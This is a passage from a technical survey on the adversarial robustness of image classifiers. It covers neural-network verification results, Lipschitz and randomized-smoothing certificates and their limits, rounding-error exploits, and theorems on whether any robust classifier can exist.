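Solvers have become much faster since 2017, when some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days and others never finished. Three solvers now complete all 186 tasks within about two minutes each. Branching, which splits a problem into cases, contributes a lot. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then linear relaxations without branching, produced only 544 proofs. This result somewhat overstates the benefit of branching, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed tasks that simple relaxations could already prove.

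The results for large networks need careful interpretation. The VGG-16 tasks range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, so a perfect score does not mean the network is robust in the usual sense. The transformers have only two or three layers, and the attacker's radius is an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. Another solver, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. But the designers had removed images with known adversarial examples, so the benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof.

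The certified-training benchmark gives a better idea of the current limit. Its six networks were built to be certifiable. α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 test images and still left 5% of the cases undecided overall, and 14% for one network, so nobody knows whether the networks are robust on those images.

### Lipschitz bounds

Another approach limits how fast the network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by any distance changes the output by at most K times that distance. If the network's score is 0.3 and K is 2, no change shorter than 0.15 can bring the score to zero. In general, the certified radius is the margin (here, 0.3) divided by K. With several classes, the method computes a radius for the top label against each rival and keeps the smallest.

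Computing the exact K of a deep network is difficult, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, *LipNeXt*, 2026). For ℓ2 distances, the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU layer has a constant of 1, because it never moves two values further apart.

In the example network, the first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂), which stretches every vector by √2. Taking the difference of the two results also has a Lipschitz constant of √2, so the constant for the whole network is at most √2 × √2 = 2. At the input (1, 0) the score is 0.3, which gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.3/2 = 0.15. This is exactly the distance to the nearest input with a score of zero, (1, 0.15). Every input the ℓ∞ attacker could reach is within an ℓ2 distance of 0.141, so the Lipschitz bound proves robustness here, where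 the interval method could not.

It does so well here because the first layer stretches all directions equally. Suppose instead that one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the next multiplies x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 10. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product of the layer constants is 100, which makes the certified radius 100 times too small.

Designers avoid such losses by building networks from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. LipNeXt uses this approach in networks with one to two billion parameters. However, the constraint severely limits convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single-channel image, with the edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and, if the entry is −1, reverse the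 sign of its pixel values.

In return, the certificate takes very little compute. K is the same for every image, so one pass through the network gives both the prediction and its radius. The method uses no sampling, and the guarantee has no error probability.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier without analysing its internal structure. It builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. For each image, g returns the label that f is most likely to predict when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. The guarantees apply only to g, and f itself may remain fragile.

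The main theorem of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* gives a radius. Suppose that, under the noise, f returns the top label with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same label for every input within the ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.326 for p = 0.99. If pixel values are measured from 0 to 1, and σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. A change of length 1.0 could move 100 pixel values by 25 steps each on the 0-to-255 scale, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

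The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, "cat" and "dog". Adding noise to an image x produces a cloud of points around it, and f labels at least 99% of the cloud "cat". An attacker who adds δ to the image shifts the cloud by δ. g's prediction changes only if at least half of the shifted cloud falls where f outputs "dog".

The question is which f would lose the most "cat" points in that shift. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two probability distributions apart, gives the answer. The worst possible f divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The problem then has only one dimension. The boundary lies 2.326σ from the centre of the original cloud, and the shift moves the centre towards it. For a shift of length |δ|, the share still labelled "cat" is

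Φ(2.326 − |δ|/σ).

With σ = 0.5, the share is 90.8% for a shift of 0.5 and 62.8% for a shift of 1.0. It falls to 50% at a shift of about 1.16, the radius in the theorem.

Any real network is at least as good as this worst case, so the certificate holds for every f. No larger radius can be certified from the two probabilities alone, because f could be the worst-case classifier, and then a change slightly larger than the radius would succeed.

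### Sampling and its error probability

For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the method estimates it by running the network on many noisy copies of the image. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies and pick the most frequent label.
2. Classify a new and much larger set, usually 10,000 to 100,000 copies, and count how often that label appears.
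3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. The usual formula is the Clopper–Pearson interval for a proportion.
4. Take 1 − p_A as the bound on p_B, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the lower bound on p_A is not above one half, abstain.

If about 99,100 of 100,000 copies get the label "cat", the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is just over 0.99, which gives the radius of 1.16. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, so someone who certifies 10,000 images this way should expect at most 10 such errors. A prediction whose bound is too high may still be robust, since real networks are rarely the worst case.

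Taking more samples increases the certified radius only slowly. At σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.91 if all 100,000 copies agree and 2.17 if all of a million do. Raising σ also increases the radius, but heavier noise makes the images harder to classify. Ordinary networks classify noisy images poorly, and Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply unless f was trained on them. So although the theorem covers any classifier, useful certificates usually require a specially trained one.

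### From an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R also covers some ℓ∞ attacks, but only small ones in high dimensions. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius ε can change all d input values by ε at once, which is a change of ℓ2 length ε√d. The certificate covers this only if ε√d is smaller than R, so the implied ℓ∞ radius is R/√d.

For a CIFAR-10 image, dividing the ℓ2 radius of 1.16 by √3,072 (about 55.4) gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.021, or 5.3/255, which is less than the usual 8/255. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the same ℓ2 radius gives 0.003, or 0.76/255, which is less than one step between pixel values in an ordinary image file.

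Certifying 8/255 on ImageNet would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Even if 100,000 samples all agreed, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. The paper on smoothing points out that high-resolution images remain recognisable under more noise than small ones, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, for example, cuts the noise by a factor of four. A larger σ can therefore make up for some of the loss as resolution increases, though 3.2 would be extreme.

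This matters for the comparison with adversarial training, where ℓ∞ is more common. According to the paper, the ℓ2 ball is the largest region that anyone can certify for Gaussian noise if they know only the class probabilities, so a better proof for that noise cannot solve the problem.

### Cheaper certificates

Running a network tens of thousands of times for one prediction is too slow for many uses. Two methods from 2026 reduce the computation by weakening or approximating part of the argument.

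Lin and colleagues replace most of the noisy runs with a calculation. They treat the network as linear near the image, estimate how the noise would spread its outputs, and draw samples from that estimated distribution instead of from the network. On two small devices, a Raspberry Pi 4 and an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, this was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. They argue on theoretical grounds that the certificates remain valid. The linear approximation is the weak point, because a deep network is close to linear only for small noise. The confidence interval accounts for error in sampling from the estimated distribution, but not for error in the estimate itself.

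In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate with a test that takes little compute, such as accepting a prediction when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of typical, unlabelled inputs. This changes the guarantee to a limit on how often, on average, the test accepts an input whose prediction an attack has changed.

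On ImageNet, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 and with a limit of 5%, the certification step needed one run of the network instead of 1,950, though finding the smoothed label still took another 50. The test accepted 56.1% of images, with a measured error rate of 2.29%, while the full method certified 70.1%. A second version, which runs the full certificate whenever the test rejects an image, accepted 72.4% and averaged 829 runs per image, compared with 2,000 for ordinary smoothing.

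The 5% limit is an average over future inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues stress that it does not hold for any particular image or class. It also holds only if the original images resemble the sample used to set the threshold. An attacker free to choose which images to alter could concentrate on those where the test tends to fail. Such a guarantee may be good enough for a service that receives mostly unaltered inputs, but it is not a proof for every image.

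### Certificates for wrong predictions

A certificate shows that a prediction is constant, but Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people easily mistake this for proof that the prediction is correct. They imagine a classifier that gives every possible input the same label with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.5, smoothing would certify a radius of 0.34 around every input, although the predictions are useless.

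An adversarial example can also have a certificate. If the attacker pushes an image far enough past the decision boundary, small further changes do not alter the wrong label. A deployed system has no access to the true label, so it cannot distinguish this certificate from one for an unaltered image. Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other safeguards, and that certificates may amount to "security theater".

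The objection does not affect certified accuracy as researchers report it, because that figure counts only correct predictions on unaltered test images with known labels. For deployed systems, Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard way to use a certificate. The system certifies each input as it arrives, at a radius equal to the attacker's limit, and abstains if it cannot. If an attacker made the input by changing an original image within that limit, the original lies inside the certified ball. Both images then get the same label, so the attack has achieved nothing. (When the allowed changes are not symmetric, the system has to certify the reverse change. If attackers can insert words, the certificate must cover deletions.)

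Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the original image lies 0.3 from the boundary. An attacker who moves it 0.5 straight across ends up 0.2 beyond the boundary, which is too close for any sound method to certify a radius of 0.5, so the system abstains. An attacker who exceeds the limit and moves the image 1.0 ends up 0.7 beyond the boundary, and the system may accept the wrong label with a valid certificate. Under this rule, apart from the small error probability of smoothing, an accepted wrong label means that the attacker exceeded the limit or that the model was already wrong about the original. Cullen and colleagues agree that the prediction stays constant if the attacker's limit is known. The remaining disagreement is whether a real defender can know that limit.

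An attacker can also deliberately make the system abstain. An image 0.6 from the boundary is safe from any change of 0.5, but a change of 0.2 can leave it only 0.4 away, and the system then refuses to answer. An answer is guaranteed to be both correct and accepted only if the original image is at least twice the attacker's limit from the boundary. Certified accuracy at radius ε therefore overstates how often such a system would give a usable answer under attack.

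Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers, who can skip searching within a published radius. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This is sensible against attackers who can only send queries, but an attacker with full knowledge of the model can compute the certificates anyway. That attacker still cannot succeed inside the certified ball.

### Rounding errors

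Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has too few digits to hold the difference. Subtracting 100,000,000 from that result gives 0, whereas exact arithmetic gives 1. If the computer subtracts before adding the 1, it also gets 1. A property proved for the exact function can therefore be false for the program that runs.

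In 2020 Jia and Rinard exploited rounding errors to find adversarial images inside regions where an exact verifier had declared a network robust. These errors are usually tiny, so attackers have to look for images whose worst-case score is almost exactly on the boundary. A network's designer can do more damage by including very large numbers that make the rounding errors matter.

The verification competition has faced the same problem. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately. Ladner and colleagues note that one solver could prove a property and another refute it, with both answers counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the conditions exactly. If its output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, it still earns points but cannot overturn another solver's proof. When an output is very close to the required value,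 the verdict still depends on the software that runs the network.

Solvers also contain ordinary bugs. In the main track, the organisers recorded one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, whose developers built it in two months with the AI system Claude Code. These counts include faulty counterexamples, so they do not give the number of false proofs.

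Defenders of certification can answer that these are faults in particular programs, which can be repaired. A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. PyRAT's developers, whose solver came third, state that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. When the margin is large, it is also enough to show that it exceeds the worst possible rounding error. To guard against bugs, the competition's organisers eventually want solvers to output full proofs that a separate, much simpler program could check.

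These repairs make the guarantee more specific. Two machines can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so a proof that accounts for rounding has to specify the system's arithmetic or allow for every order. Cullen and colleagues want certification software to follow the example of differential privacy, a mathematical method for protecting personal data. In that field, attention to deployed code led researchers to study rounding problems that the theory had ignored.

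## The case that no universal defence can exist

A certificate covers one prediction at a time, whereas a third group of researchers tries to prove limits on the robustness of every classifier. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), Bubeck and colleagues give four possible reasons why nobody has built a robust classifier for realistic tasks: none exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right training method. A universal defence, even for a single norm ball, is achievable only if the last explanation is correct.

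Theorists have proved results supporting each of the other explanations. Each result assumes something about the data, the network or the learning algorithm, and most of the dispute is about whether real tasks meet those assumptions.

### Errors close to almost every input

The geometric argument uses a classifier's ordinary error rate to work out how far a typical input is from the nearest error. For example, a classifier might get 1% of inputs wrong, where each input has 3,072 values that vary independently and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

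That depends on the shape of the error region. The defender would like the errors packed together so that few other inputs lie near them. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the main tool of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, identifies the best possible shape as a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the error region holds a share Φ(a) of all inputs, then the inputs within a distance ησ of it make up at least

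Φ(a + η).

For a 1% error rate, a is −2.33. Setting η = 2.33 gives Φ(0) = 0.5, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33σ of an error. At least 99% lie within 4.65σ.

These distances are the same in any number of dimensions, because only the position along one direction matters, but the length of a typical input grows with the square root of the dimension. That length is about 55σ here, so 2.33σ is only 4% of it. For an input the size of an ImageNet picture, 2.33σ is 0.6% of the length. Reducing errors helps little, since cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only roughly doubles the distance, from 2.33σ to 4.75σ.

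Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this reasoning on a task they could analyse fully. The inputs were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to tell which sphere a point came from. They trained a network on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million more and found no errors. A version of PGD that stayed on the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

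They also proved that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the dimension. Networks with very different designs came close to this limit. So on this dataset, a model can become much more robust only by making far fewer ordinary errors.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every space with "concentration of measure". In such a space, any set that holds at least half of the probability is close to almost every other point. Suppose an error region holds 1% of the inputs. Expanding it slightly must bring it to at least half of them, because otherwise the inputs still outside would hold more than half of the probability and yet be far from that 1%. A second small expansion then covers nearly everything.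 Gaussians, spheres, cubes and strings of independent bits all have this property. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites the case of random bits, where an attacker who flips a number of bits proportional to √n can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. For a string of 784 bits, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, about 33 flips are enough.

### Where the geometric argument stops

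These theorems don't apply to a classifier with no errors, because it has no error region to expand. Gilmer and colleagues trained such a classifier using a simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, more than half of the coefficients were outside the range, although the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. The errors in different directions nearly always cancelled out, but an attacker could choose inputs for which they added up.

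*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to separate the two spheres. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere are almost always about √2 times its radius apart. Linking all pairs of points closer than a suitable threshold therefore turns the inner sphere into one dense cluster and leaves the points on the outer sphere isolated. Small changes to a point do not alter this pattern, so a classifier can use it to be robust on all but a tiny share of inputs, in the same task where the standard networks failed.

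The strength of the geometric argument also depends on the norm. The Gaussian calculation above used ℓ2 distance. For ℓ∞, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) proves that the best error region for the defender, when values are independent, is a half-space that depends on a single value, such as "this pixel is unusually dark". An ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 values, but only the change to that one value has any effect. If σ is a quarter of the range from black to white, an attacker with ε = 8/255 can move that value by only 0.13σ. The theorem then guarantees only that the error rate rises from 1% to 1.4%. The simplest version of the argument therefore gives a very weak bound for ℓ∞ perturbations, the most common perturbation set in the field.

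### Ceilings that apply even to perfect classifiers

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates theorems that start from an existing error rate from those that hold for every classifier. Proofs of the second, stronger kind work by pairing inputs from different classes. Suppose a cat picture and a dog picture are less than 2ε apart. An attacker can turn either one into the image halfway between them, and any label the classifier gives that image is wrong for one of the two. If the two classes are equally common and a share m of each can be paired this way, every classifier has a robust error of at least m/2. Finding the best pairing is an optimal-transport problem, which means finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

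Fawzi and colleagues derive an upper limit on the robustness of any classifier by assuming that images come from a smooth generative model, a function that turns a list of random Gaussian numbers into a picture. A classifier divides the space of these lists into regions, one per label. If there are two equally common labels, the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all lists lie within a distance of 0.67 of the dividing line. This is a small distance, since a typical list of 100 numbers has a Euclidean norm of about 10. Moving a list across the line changes the label, but because the model is smooth, such a small move changes the picture only by a limited amount. The proof does not depend on whether the labels are correct, so the limit also applies to people classifying these images.

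To estimate the theorem's limit on robustness, Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generative model with 100 random inputs to CIFAR-10. They estimated that for a quarter of images, some change of at most 10% of the image's length must alter the label, whatever the classifier. A change of 0.02% was enough to alter the label given by an ordinary network, and 0.2% was enough for a network trained with PGD. The theorem therefore left room for the best defence of the time to improve fifty-fold.

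Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, avoid the generative model and assume only that no class is too concentrated. They treat images as points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density a class reaches anywhere, compared with an even spread over the whole cube. For any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube, the share of images that it misclassifies, or that have an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, is at least

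1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If a class were spread evenly across the cube, U would be 1 and a change of length 1 would work on 99.97% of its images. But real pictures occupy a tiny part of the cube. Even if each value in a class were only restricted to half of its range, U would be 2^3072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18.4, enough to move every value by a third of the range.

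Shafahi and colleagues recognise this, and their paper is less pessimistic than its title suggests. In one thought experiment, they enlarge MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They prove that this increases the dimension without changing the best achievable robustness, measured relative to the length of the image vector. High dimension alone therefore does not make images harder to defend. In their experiments, enlarged digits with 3,136 pixels were much easier to defend than CIFAR-10 pictures with 3,072 values. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, and conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed" because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

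### Accuracy against robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1, and one feature matches it 95% of the time. Each of the other d features is noise with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label, by η = 3/√d.

Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but together they predict the label better than the strong feature does. With d = 3,072, η is about 0.054, and a classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or about 0.11, can give the weak features of a +1 input the same distribution as those of a −1 input, and the averaging classifier is then almost always wrong.

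A short proof shows that no classifier can avoid this. It uses inputs whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features point to −1. These inputs are rare without an attack and nearly all have the label −1, but under attack they are common and nearly all have the label +1. A classifier that answers −1 on them therefore does well without an attack and badly under attack, and one that answers +1 does the reverse. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

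However, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without this attack. The theorem rules out combining robustness with the last few percentage points of accuracy. It applies because the attacker can erase real evidence about the label that even an ideal observer could not recover. Photographs altered by 8/255 seem different, since people can still tell what they show. Robust image classifiers do lose clean accuracy in practice, but this theorem does not prove that they must.

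### How large a robust network must be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, link smoothness to size. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, as large networks usually do. Its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of the order of

√(nd/p).

Fitting n labels takes only about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the number of values in each input. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images of 3,072 values, so nd is about 154 million. By this formula, a network with 1.5 million parameters would have to be at least ten times as steep as one with 154 million.

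The proof uses concentration of measure again. In a concentrated space, a smooth function takes almost the same value nearly everywhere, so the probability that a given smooth function matches the noise in n labels is only about exp(−nd/L²), where L is its Lipschitz constant. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L².

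The law assumes noisy labels, concentrated inputs and parameters of reasonable size, and its constants are not precise enough to predict the threshold for a real dataset. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which should lower the number of parameters needed. The law implies that a small network that fits its noisy training data must be steep somewhere, but it does not guarantee that a large one will be smooth. It is therefore an argument against small robust networks, and it suggests that earlier failures may partly reflect too few parameters.

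Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. According to the summary in *Adversarial robustness of artificial intelligence* (Bungert, Higham and Thesing, 2026), for any fixed ReLU network architecture there is a training set on which no network of that architecture is both accurate and stable, though a larger network is both. This rules out a single architecture that suits every possible task, the most ambitious sense of "universal", but leaves open whether a suitable network can be built for any particular task.

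### When a robust classifier exists but nobody can find it

Bubeck and colleagues' 2018 paper begins with good news for defenders. For a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a modest number of examples is enough to find it, provided that computing time is unlimited. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible data distributions, so even 2^d possibilities require a number of examples proportional to d. (Other theorems show that learning robustly can still take many more examples than ordinary learning.)

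They then construct a task on which computing time is the obstacle. A simple linear classifier learns it easily if there is no attacker. A classifier that withstands large changes also exists, but no efficient "statistical query" algorithm can find one that withstands even small changes. A statistical query algorithm learns only from approximate averages over the data, such as the average loss or its gradient. Most common training methods, including gradient descent on large batches, can be described this way.

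This lower bound requires no unproved assumption about computational hardness, because it limits the information the algorithm can access. An algorithm that uses individual examples in some other way could therefore get around it. In a second paper that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck and colleagues covered all efficient algorithms by assuming that secure pseudorandom generators exist. These generators stretch a short secret key into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from a random one. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

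Both tasks are artificial and hide the robust signal much as a cipher hides a message. Nothing indicates that the difference between cats and dogs is hidden this way, and people learn it from examples. The results still show that robust learning can be intractable where ordinary learning is easy, so the existence of a robust classifier does not guarantee that anyone can train it.

### Detecting attacks instead of resisting them

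Gilmer and colleagues doubt that refusing to classify suspicious inputs would avoid these limits in the case of their spheres. Almost every error there is a short distance from a correctly classified point, so adversarial examples have no feature that distinguishes them from ordinary errors.

Tramèr (2021) gives a more general reason in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a system handles attacks of size up to ε by either giving the right label or rejecting the input, and accepts unaltered inputs. One can turn it into a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands attacks of size ε/2:

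1. Take the input, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2.
2. Search everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the system accepts.
3. Return the label that the system gives to that input.

The search always succeeds because the unaltered original is within the search range and the system accepts it. If the search finds a different input first, that input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the system either rejects it or labels it correctly. Since the system accepted it, the label is correct.

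Fawzi and colleagues had used a similar construction in the same year as the spheres paper. They replaced each input with the nearest picture their generative model could produce, and proved that the resulting classifier is at least half as robust to arbitrary changes as the original is to natural-looking ones.

Tramèr's search would take far too long to run on real images, so the reduction does not produce a usable classifier. It is a way to check claims. Tramèr applied it to published detectors and found that most of the reported results would imply classifiers far more robust than any known, which suggests that the detectors were not as good as their tests indicated. But because the search is so slow, an efficient detector could still exist where no efficient robust classifier does. Any ceiling on what classifiers can achieve does carry over to detectors at twice the radius, while a limit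 on computing time does not. (Cryptographic assumptions have since yielded separate limits on filters for language-model prompts.)

### Networks with random weights

Other theorems concern untrained networks, whose weights are still random. The simplest case is a linear classifier with N random weights, which labels an input by the sign of its score. If the input has length √N and the weight vector has length 1, the score is typically about 1 in size. Moving the input a distance of about 1 straight towards the boundary where the score is zero is enough to change the sign. For N = 3,072, that distance is about 1.8% of the input's length.

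By 2023 theorists had proved the same for fully connected networks of constant depth and any width. Convolutional networks, which most image classifiers of the period used, took longer because they reuse the same weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved the result for them by considering rotations of the input. Because the first layer is random, a rotated input behaves like the original input given to a newly drawn network. In networks with symmetric activations, exactly half of the rotations give each label, and by the isoperimetric inequality nearly every rotation is close to one with the opposite label. The proof also covers ReLU networks of constant depth, but it gives no method for finding the adversarial example.

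*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, for any fixed input of bounded size, a single gradient step changes the label with probability at least 95%. For typical inputs, the step's length is close to the shortest possible. The proof shows that the network's score is small, that the score's gradient is not, and that the gradient barely changes over the distance needed to bring the score to zero. The theorem requires constant depth, layers that do not widen much, and smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. Both results are informative only for inputs with many numbers at each position, whereas a colour photograph has three.

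The larger limitation is that these theorems concern untrained networks, which nobody uses. An untrained network's labels are arbitrary, so a defence has nothing to preserve. The theorems explain why networks are fragile when training starts, and perhaps why they stay fragile under ordinary training, which never penalises fragility. They don't limit how robust networks can become when training does penalise it. Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way, and they were far more robust than ordinary ones of the same design.

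### How concentrated real images are

Whether the geometric theorems matter for images depends on how concentrated image datasets are. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a method for estimating this. The method searches for a region that contains a given share of the images, representing a classifier's errors, and has as few other images as possible within ε of it. If there is a region with few other images nearby, the geometry does not prevent a hypothetical classifier that makes errors only in that region from being robust.

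Prescott and colleagues restricted the search to half-spaces, for which a simple formula gives every image's distance to the region. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the earlier method had found that robust accuracy could be at least 82%, and theirs raised this to more than 93%. Mądry and colleagues' network was 45.8% accurate under their strongest attack. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration cannot be the main reason why image classifiers are vulnerable. Gilmer and colleagues had found the same for MNIST. They constructed an error region that contained 1% of the digits, and the average ℓ2 distance from a digit to an error was 6.6. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3.

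These measurements show that the theorems leave plenty of room for robust classifiers, but not that anyone can build one. Prescott and colleagues point out that finding such a classifier might be much harder than proving that it could exist. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) argue that the error regions that would allow the most robustness are unrealistic. If the data form two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, the ideal error region lies on the side of one cloud farthest from the other. The inputs there are the easiest to classify, and no sensible classifier would get them wrong. Real errors gather near the boundary between the classes, where a small change can turn many more inputs into errors.

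Zhang and Evans therefore require the error region to contain ambiguous images. They use CIFAR-10 test images that have each been labelled by many people. To score an image, they subtract the share of people who chose the official label from 1, then add the share who chose the most popular alternative. An image that everyone calls a cat scores 0. If the official label is cat and 60% call it a cat and 40% a dog, it scores 0.8. Images that leading models misclassify score much higher than random images. Once the error region has to match those scores, the estimated limit on robustness falls well below the earlier figures.

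This revives part of the pessimistic case in a weaker form. The lower limit applies to classifiers that make the same kinds of errors as current ones, which a better classifier might not make. The limit also has a different cause, which is that some 32 × 32 pictures are hard even for people to identify, and no defence can be expected to protect a label that was already doubtful.

### The space between classes

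The pairing argument gives no ceiling if images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured this distance on standard datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels were about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞, while 2ε is only about 0.063 at the usual ε of 8/255.

With such a gap, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest natural image is perfectly accurate and robust. An image moved by at most ε remains closer to its original than to any image in another class, so its label cannot change. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not conflict in principle on these datasets, and that the conflict seen in practice comes from the training methods.

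To label each input by its nearest natural image, the classifier would need a labelled list of every image it might receive. With only the training images, it performs poorly on new CIFAR-10 pictures, because the closest training image often shows something else. The gap between classes was also measured on a finite sample. Some photographs of cats and dogs are surely closer together than any in the dataset, and a dataset of ambiguous pictures would have smaller gaps. The ceiling on robust accuracy depends on how common such pairs are, and Yang and colleagues found none close enough to matter in 50,000 training images.

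The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues assumes that images come from a generative model that is both smooth and very high-dimensional. Human vision provides evidence, independent of any list of images, that this assumption fails for natural images, which matter most. People recognise objects accurately, and changes of 8/255 rarely mislead them. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their theorem would apply to people as well, so if people really are robust, natural images cannot come from such a model.

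Human vision only partly proves that a robust classifier can exist. Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so human vision has never faced the kind of attack that defeats networks. When Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people images for less than a tenth of a second, changes designed to fool networks also shifted people's answers. People also make mistakes, and nothing guarantees that a computer can learn whatever they do from the same labelled images. Still, human vision is strong evidence against any claim that small changes must defeat every accurate classifier of everyday pictures.

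### What causes adversarial examples

If neither geometry nor overlapping classes explains the failures, something about how networks learn must cause them. The two best-developed explanations of this kind have different implications for whether a defence is possible.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain faint patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse, like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task. People don't notice these patterns, but networks learn them because training rewards anything that predicts the label. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 training images so that a network assigned each to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled them to match. Nearly every label in the new dataset looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on these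 images classified about 63% of ordinary test images correctly. The adversarial changes must therefore have carried information that was useful on unaltered images.

In this account, the vulnerability comes from the data and the training objective, so a larger network trained in the ordinary way would rely on the same non-robust patterns. Robust optimisation is the right kind of remedy because it makes these patterns useless during training, though it is expected to reduce clean accuracy somewhat. How much accuracy remains depends on how well the robust patterns alone predict the label. People's ability to recognise objects in photographs suggests that these patterns are good enough for most images of this kind.

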